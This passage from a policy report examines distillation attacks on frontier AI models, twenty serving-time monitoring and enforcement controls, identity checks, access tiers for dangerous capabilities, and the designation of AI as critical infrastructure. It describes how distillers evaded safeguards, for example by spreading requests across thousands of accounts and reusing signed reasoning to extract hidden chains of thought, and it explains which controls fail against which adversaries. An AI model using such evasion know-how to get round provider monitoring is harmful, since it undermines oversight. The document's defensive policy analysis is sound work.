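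This makes it risky to follow the advisory's recommendation that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the stolen answers less valuable. An honest customer who is banned knows about it and can appeal, but one who is given slightly wrong answers can't tell and might use them to write medical software. Asking flagged customers to prove their identity is safer, and Anthropic already does this when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country.

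Stronger defences also push distillers towards other models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that its staff considered less protected. This is a reason to set a common minimum standard rather than let each developer decide. The minimum would have to be high because, according to the joint advisory, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data even from Fable 5.

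IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that policy also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A distiller needs accelerators to train the student model, so a government could refuse chip licences to a company caught distilling. That threat seems more credible than a lawsuit against a company with few assets in the United States. It would have little effect, however, on a company that already uses Huawei chips.

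### Twenty mechanisms at the point of use

Detecting distillers is one part of a wider set of controls. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari, applies the method of the earlier hardware survey to models in use. The paper sorts twenty mechanisms into three groups. Monitoring records what a service is doing, verification checks whether those records are true, and enforcement limits what the service will do.

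| Group | Commercial technology exists | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Token counts; counts of hidden reasoning and reused text; region that served a request; tracing requests to accounts | Sorting work by which parts of the model it activates; energy use per request |
| Verification | Signed tool calls; reports of ability tests; records of sources; visible reasoning | Attested serving; mathematical proof that a given model ran; a certificate for each answer |
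| Enforcement | Access licences; output filters; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; rules for agents; isolated workspaces; off-switches | None |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are based on commercial technology, but they are not necessarily ready to serve as regulation. For example, developers publish test reports without any independent proof that the tests happened as described. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second reviewer rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating.

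Token counting is a simple example of monitoring.

1. A request arrives with an API key, and the provider looks up the account that owns it.
2. The serving software counts the tokens in the question, the hidden reasoning and the answer.
3. The provider stores the counts with the account and the time, and uses them to work out the bill.
4. A second program compares the account with its own past and with similar accounts, and alerts staff to sudden changes.

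Providers already take the first three steps because they need to charge for usage. A regulator could therefore quickly require the records, though they show only how much a customer used, not what the customer used it for.

Signed tool calls are an example of verification. An AI agent often calls another program, or tool, for tasks such as looking up a patient's record.

1. The model writes the request to the tool, sometimes along with the reasoning behind it.
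2. The provider's server uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the exact text.
3. The customer's software runs the tool and returns the result, together with the signed text.
4. The server checks the signature. If anyone has changed even one character, the check fails and the server can refuse to continue.

Anthropic and Google both offer versions of this. Ansari rates signing the most robust of the twenty mechanisms because it depends on cryptography rather than on the operator's good behaviour. However, only the provider can check the signature, so an outside inspector still has to trust the provider. Signing also gave distillers a new method of extraction. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had used genuine signatures on Claude's reasoning to recover the reasoning itself.

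Rate limits are a form of enforcement. Each account has an allowance that refills every minute, and the server rejects requests once it runs out. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its highest up to 4,000. At those rates, one account could send 72,000 requests a day on the lowest tier or 5.8 million on the highest. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic set these limits to share out capacity, so they are far too high to stop a distiller.

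Ansari then tests the mechanisms against opponents of three strengths in four roles: the model's developer, the organisation that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, and three are adequate against a state posing as a user.

None of the controls is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Seventeen fail outright because the state controls the machines that would count the tokens, apply the filters and respond to the off-switch. Ansari rates attestation, signing and rate limits as partly effective. That rating seems too high for rate limits, since a state using its own accelerators doesn't depend on a provider's quota.

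These controls still matter a good deal outside the richest countries. As Ansari notes, much of the world hosts no frontier training, so its governments can regulate only how people use the finished models.

### Checking who the user is

A provider that rents out a large cluster can check who the customer is when they sign the contract. A model service has far more customers and much smaller sales, so it can't investigate everyone. In practice, the checks get stricter as the access becomes more sensitive.

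| Access | Typical check | Who can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary use | Email address or phone number, payment card | Anyone with a stolen card |
| Suspicious accounts | Identity document | A real person who resells access |
| Sensitive security or biology work | Identity, employer and purpose | A dishonest insider, or a thief with the insider's login |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic strengthened checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, which it considers high-risk.

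Splitting work among many accounts defeats most checks that look at one account at a time. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged about 860 exchanges per account per day, which would stand out. Moonshot spread its forwarded requests over 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many honest users send in a morning.

Identity checks and usage limits work much better together. A distiller who wants to send N requests a day needs N / c identities if each verified person may send c. For 3 million requests a day and a limit of 500 per person, that is 6,000 identities. At a black-market price of $100 each (an invented figure), they would cost $600,000, and the distiller would have to pay again after each round of bans. A limit of 50 would raise the number to 60,000, but it would also severely restrict programmers who run agents all day. Providers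 could keep limits low for new customers and raise them as an account builds up a record.

Resellers are the hardest case because the person who passes the check isn't the one using the model. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A rule for resellers would have to require them to identify their customers and give the developer enough information to tell those customers apart.

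Identity checks create two privacy risks. The first is that customers' identity documents can be stolen. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers had gained access to images of about 70,000 users' government IDs through a company that handled its customer support. A provider can reduce this risk by having a specialist check the ID and then delete the image. Some people, such as dissidents and abuse victims, have good reasons to avoid giving their names, which is a reason not to require identity checks for ordinary, low-volume use.

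The second part is the record of what people ask. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Such arrangements protect hospitals, but according to Anthropic, researchers at state-linked laboratories have also exploited them to avoid detection. Ansari argues that monitoring individual questions is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. Anthropic's findings support this, since its investigators could read Chinese police engineers' plans and a researcher's unpublished progress reports. A provider can just as easily see the drafts of a law firm that has done nothing wrong.

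### Who gets the dangerous abilities

Some model abilities help both defenders and attackers, so applying the same restrictions to every user either blocks honest experts or helps criminals. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to this problem for models that are very good at finding security flaws.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Tarre reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) that OpenAI opened its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the programme's highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can look for flaws in compiled software without the source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber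 for vetted researchers*.

The smaller group is much easier to protect. If each member independently had a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of its login, the chance of at least one loss would be 4% among 40 members and 95% among 3,000. But 40 organisations maintain only a small part of the world's software. A volunteer whose code runs in thousands of products may need the model more than a large bank does, but is less likely to be invited.

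OpenAI has since tried to make the larger group safer. Its programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI says eligibility for individuals involves an identity check and hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password useless on its own. It also considers the applicant's intended use and ability to improve security for others. For at least one model, standard safeguards apply unless a request asks for the looser ones. This limits accidents but wouldn't stop a thief who knew about the setting. On balance, the wider programme seems better for finding flaws that a software update can fix, provided the checks are this strict.

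Access to the strongest biological abilities needs to be limited to a smaller group. Anthropic describes a customer of the relay mentioned above who spent about an hour with Claude drafting a grant application to study how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The proposal aimed to find genes whose removal weakens the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Claude helped, and Anthropic's filter did not block the work, because the research had legitimate uses and was explicitly meant to weaken the virus. After this and similar cases involving venoms and toxins, the company concluded that filters cannot reliably detect an expert's intent, and that it can safely offer these abilities only to trusted users.

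That conclusion seems right, but it lets a few companies decide which scientists get the best tools. A researcher in Nigeria could be refused access because their university is little known. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the unfairness without weakening the checks much.

### When no provider stands in between

All of these controls work only when a provider sees the request. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an account, a log or an outside filter, and can retrain it to remove the refusals built into the weights.

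Distributed serving weakens oversight in another way. Networks such as Petals split a model across many people's computers, each of which does part of the calculation. An off-switch on one computer achieves little if other computers can take over its work, and a rule about where a model may run is hard to apply when the computers producing a single answer are in several countries.

According to Ansari, some researchers argue that capable open-weight models have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. Others argue that restricting open models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Ansari would fall back on governing the accelerators, using the chip-level mechanisms from the earlier survey.

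A chip registry is a limited fallback. It could help inspectors find a group running thousands of copies of a large model, which would need many accelerators, but not someone running a small model on a laptop. Governments could instead require testing before anyone publishes the weights of a very capable model, because refusing permission has no effect after publication. But this rule would bind only developers within reach of the law, and if it were too strict, it would block the open-weight models that a hospital could run as a backup when every commercial service is down.

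Serving controls are therefore mainly a way to gain time. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If that gap holds, an ability that requires a verified account today may be in a model anyone can download within a year, perhaps sooner if distillation speeds up copying. In seven months, defenders can use the restricted model to find and repair many software flaws before comparable models are freely available. The delay is much less useful in biology, where a new vaccine usually takes years.

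## Whether to designate AI as critical infrastructure

Export controls apply to chips, security standards to clusters and identity checks to customers. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would bring all three layers of the compute stack under the same national programme as dams, hospitals and banks. AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors the United States recognises, although much of the equipment it runs on arguably already belongs to the information technology sector.

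### What the law requires and what the status brings

A 2001 US law defines infrastructure as critical if its "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The law sets no numerical threshold for "debilitating". It applies to individual systems and assets, so a single data centre can qualify without the creation of a new sector.

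CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposed four tests in 2021 for deciding when an industry deserves sector status. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report that calls for an AI sector, uses all four:

- The sector's members provide a common function to the economy, government or society.
- Disruption of the sector would be debilitating.
- Existing laws and institutions don't adequately manage the risks that run across it.
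- The sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with the status.

A designated sector gets a lead agency that shares intelligence with companies, gives them technical help and supports them in emergencies, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Homeland Security Launches New Critical Infrastructure Security Guidance*. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* also lists among the benefits incident response, security software and real-time warnings, which are often free.

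Designation does not by itself create binding security rules. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* points out that lead agencies are not regulators. NSM-22, the April 2024 presidential memorandum that governs the system, acknowledged that voluntary measures had not worked well enough. Water, for example, has been a critical sector for more than two decades, but when the Environmental Protection Agency tried in 2023 to make states check water utilities' cybersecurity, three states sued and the agency withdrew the requirement.

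Designating AI as critical infrastructure would probably require AI companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, directs CISA to impose these requirements on companies in critical sectors. The largest AI companies may have to report anyway, if CISA counts them as part of the IT sector.

### The case for a single AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation would include four components in the new sector: model development, compute infrastructure such as data centres, chip design and manufacturing, and the systems that deliver models to users. It mainly argues that a problem in one component spreads to the others. Many services depend on a handful of models, so a compromised model could pass a flaw on to everything built on it. Each developer has good reasons to protect itself but not the rest of the supply chain.

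The group wants the president to create the sector, order intelligence estimates of the threats to it and identify the companies whose failure would do the most harm. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop that CISA should lead because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that affect more than one. The lead agency could also help speed up permits for new infrastructure and coordinate use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production.

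Separately, the group asks Congress to have a CISA task force audit data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards. Those standards are the strongest part of the plan, but they would depend on Congress more than on the designation.

CISA had earlier proposed evaluating two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology and biological materials). In 2023 a think tank, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, also argued for designating space. NSM-22 left both out. Senior officials said that space was already so much a part of other sectors that a separate one didn't make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't unusual enough to justify one.

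Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. It also argues that poisoned training data, stolen weights and distillation have no parallel in other sectors. That answers the objection to the bioeconomy fairly well, but the space precedent is harder to answer, because the group treats AI's spread through finance, energy and government as a reason to create a sector, whereas officials treated the same feature of space systems as a reason not to.

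### The response in Washington

Former officials were sympathetic but doubtful about the details. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that frontier models would one day be designated critical infrastructure, perhaps through the existing IT and communications sectors. But he predicted that agencies would fight over who leads, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have done much to shape AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, expects the government eventually to designate OpenAI, Anthropic and data-centre operators, but warned that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they work. In testimony to Congress in April, Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who co-wrote the think tank's case for a space sector, treated data centres as part of the communications and IT sectors (Montgomery, 2026).

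CISA was already moving away from broad sectors before the August report. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, wants to focus on the specific systems whose loss would do the most damage. Andersen described AI as something that critical infrastructure produces, and said that the things that make it work, such as data centres, are "probably critical".

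In July, CISA also set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework for councils in which companies and officials coordinate. It replaces one that the administration scrapped in 2025. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA employee, explains that some of these councils can work on cross-sector problems, and suggests AI threats as a subject. Hayden says the framework also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

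That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a platform on which AI companies, utilities and banks divide up the work of finding and fixing software flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It came out of a June executive order that rules out compulsory licensing of AI models (The National Law Review, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*). Gold Eagle shows that coordination doesn't require a new critical infrastructure sector, but it is meant to protect everyone's software from AI-assisted hackers and does little to keep AI services running.

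On 25 November, the White House announced that it would reorganise its cybersecurity teams under two security councils. A joint statement on 2 December from CISA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director came closer to the August report's view of the industry. The agencies grouped AI developers, cloud providers and chip companies as the "key components" of one ecosystem, but mentioned "our critical infrastructure providers" separately, in the passage quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). The administration seems to accept that these companies need to work together, but it had not designated them as a critical infrastructure sector by 5 December.

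### Applying the tests to each layer

CISA's tests give different answers for factories, research clusters and serving networks.

| Test | Chip factories | Research clusters | Serving networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common function | Yes, but for many industries | Barely, since each serves its owner | Yes |
| Debilitating loss | Yes, after some months | No, unless theft counts | Not yet |
| Gap in existing rules | Partial | Large | Large |
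| Benefit from coordination | Small for plants abroad | Large | Large |

Losing Taiwan's fabs would be debilitating by any definition, but an American designation would do little to prevent it. Most of the plants are outside the United States, and a lead agency could not lift a blockade. The US government already has subsidies and export controls for chip fabrication. Designation might help protect the power and water supplies of the Arizona plants, a useful but modest benefit.

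Fabs also fit awkwardly into the sector as the August report defines it, because its members must exist primarily for AI. A plant that makes both accelerators and phone chips could enter or leave the sector as its orders changed.

Research clusters fail the legal test because it concerns "incapacity or destruction," and the main danger to them is the theft of model weights, which would leave the clusters running. The government could argue that an enemy would use the stolen model to disable something else, but that stretches the definition. Research clusters still have a strong case for government attention, because no federal law sets a minimum level of security for model weights, and developers need intelligence and vetting help that only the government can give.

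Serving networks are the hardest case to decide. Their outages have so far lasted hours and mostly slowed people down. The US economy produces about $85 billion a day, so if losing every AI service cut output by 1%, a three-week loss would cost about $18 billion, which is painful but far from debilitating. If companies had replaced enough staff with AI agents for the cut to reach 10%, the cost would be about $180 billion, not far below the damage from Hurricane Katrina in today's money. Both percentages are invented for illustration. A failure at one provider would cost much less. Serving as a whole therefore probably doesn't meet the test yet, but it could within a few years. Some military uses may meet it sooner, since harm to national security is enough on its own.

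No layer clearly passes all four tests. The proposed sector passes only if the layers' results are combined. Losing the factories would be debilitating, while the gap in the rules and most of the benefit from coordination are in the clusters and serving networks. This seriously weakens the case for a single sector, because designation would help the factories least, even though losing them would do the most harm.

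### One sector or narrower regimes

A combined sector would still have an advantage, because an agency responsible for the whole chain might foresee how a problem in one part would affect another. For example, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory eventually limits how many users a service can handle. Under separate regimes, each regulator could assume that another was watching for such problems.

A cross-sector council could do the same job if companies trusted it enough to speak openly, but they may not. ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections of the system it replaced, and Smart Cities Dive reports that some industries stopped discussing sensitive matters with the government after losing those protections. Congress could restore them in a short law, which would be easier than deciding who should lead a new sector.

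Combining the rules for serving networks and research clusters is harder than combining their meetings, because serving networks need spare copies of a model, while research clusters should keep as few copies as possible. A single standard would be either too vague to change anything or wrong for one of them.

The proposed boundary would also cause problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include infrastructure that companies build specifically for AI, such as power plants on a data centre's site. A gas turbine there would then belong to the AI sector, even though identical turbines elsewhere belong to the energy sector.

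CISA may not have the staff to take on more work. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. It has since hired more than 200 people and plans to hire over 400 more, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. If CISA started with about 3,300 employees, these hires, including the planned ones, would replace a little over half of the staff it lost.

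For now, the government would do better to add the most important data centres and model services by name to existing sectors, and to use separate laws for weight security and chip supply. This would fit the national cyber strategy of March 2026, which already lists data centres among the infrastructure to strengthen, according to Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries*. But the list can become outdated, so CISA would need to review it at least once a year.

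### How Britain and the EU do it

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The government promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to its security agencies and help in emergencies, but it imposed no new security duties.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add those duties. It would cover data centres with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own work. Operators would have to report attacks and manage security risks. The worst breaches of these duties could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill would cover any large research cluster in Britain, since a frontier cluster draws far more than 10 megawatts.

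The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, focuses on companies and the services they provide, including cloud and data-centre services. Providers of these services must manage security risks, give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. NIS2 also covers electronics manufacturers, including chip manufacturers, but supervisors generally check these companies only after signs of a problem. For companies the directive treats as essential, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

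NIS2's definition of data-centre services excludes sites that a company runs only for itself, so a developer's research cluster could fall outside the directive. The cluster would be covered if the developer also counted as a cloud provider, because the duties would then extend to the company's other systems. Selling access to a model through an API probably counts as cloud computing, since the directive defines that term broadly, but the directive has no category for AI models.

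NIS2's companion directive on critical entities covers sabotage, natural disasters and other non-cyber threats. It exempts digital infrastructure from its main duties because NIS2 already applies there, and it doesn't cover chipmaking. NIS2 does require companies to protect their systems from physical events, but its supervisors are often cybersecurity agencies, which probably know much less about drones and fires than about hacking.

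| Regime | Chip factories | Research clusters | Serving networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK designation of 2024 | No | Data centres | Data centres |
| UK bill | Only if designated as a critical supplier | Yes, above the size limit | Data centres above the size limit |
| EU NIS2 directive | Yes, with lighter supervision | Not if purely in-house | Cloud and data-centre services |
| EU critical-entities directive | No | Exempt from the main duties | Exempt from the main duties |

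Neither Britain nor the EU has created a critical infrastructure sector for AI. Britain's example suggests that designating infrastructure as critical is quicker than imposing binding duties, which needed a separate bill.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would regulate frontier AI directly, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

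- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

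These measures apply mainly to models and developers, so they would affect infrastructure largely indirectly. Evaluators inside a company would probably need access to its research clusters, so more people could leak weights. Blocking a model would mean cutting it off at the serving network, as with the order that withdrew Fable 5 in June. Testing and approving models would not give hospitals a backup or create a second source of chips.

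All three bills would also put the regulator in the Department of Commerce, while the August report's preferred agency is CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security. If Congress passed one of the bills and the president created an AI sector under CISA, the same companies would answer to two agencies.

### Objections to designation

Federal cybersecurity reporting requirements already overlap. The Government Accountability Office examined 117 federal rules and found that 80 had overlapping requirements, according to CyberScoop's *CIRCIA*. Creating an AI sector with its own reports would make this worse. Letting a company file one report that every agency accepts would fix the problem, and would be worth doing even without a new sector.

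Designation could also protect the companies that are already ahead. They would get government security help, perhaps faster permits, and regular contact with officials through councils that can meet in private. Investors might expect the government to rescue a company it had officially called essential. Opening the security services to smaller developers and publishing summaries of the meetings would reduce some of these advantages. The expectation of a rescue is harder to remove, and the best answer is probably to make sure essential customers can switch to another provider.

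Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data-security company Rubrik, supports designation in a column for SC Media but warns that rigid checklists become obsolete almost immediately. He wants companies to plan for rapid recovery and rules to focus on results. Rubrik sells recovery software, so it has an interest in that advice, but the advice is still good for serving networks, where a regulator can test how long a provider takes to restore service. It works less well for research clusters, where the main danger is theft. Some fixed requirements, such as shielded rooms, also stay useful for years.

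The most serious objection is that designation could give the state more influence over AI companies and their critics. CISA's director can approve or remove any member of the new sector councils, so a company that angered the administration could lose its seat. But designation would add fairly little to the government's power to coerce AI companies, which the Fable 5 order showed is already considerable.

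Surveillance of critics is the greater worry. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that the status would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens, and cites unnamed sources who say its main effect would be more surveillance of the industry's critics. Companies do need to tell the police about credible threats to data centres. But the concern has some precedent, since more than a dozen states raised the penalties for trespassing at critical infrastructure after protests against oil pipelines. Any law that creates an AI sector should therefore limit information-sharing to technical signs of an attack and specific threats of violence or sabotage, and should forbid companies and agencies from collecting information about lawful protest.
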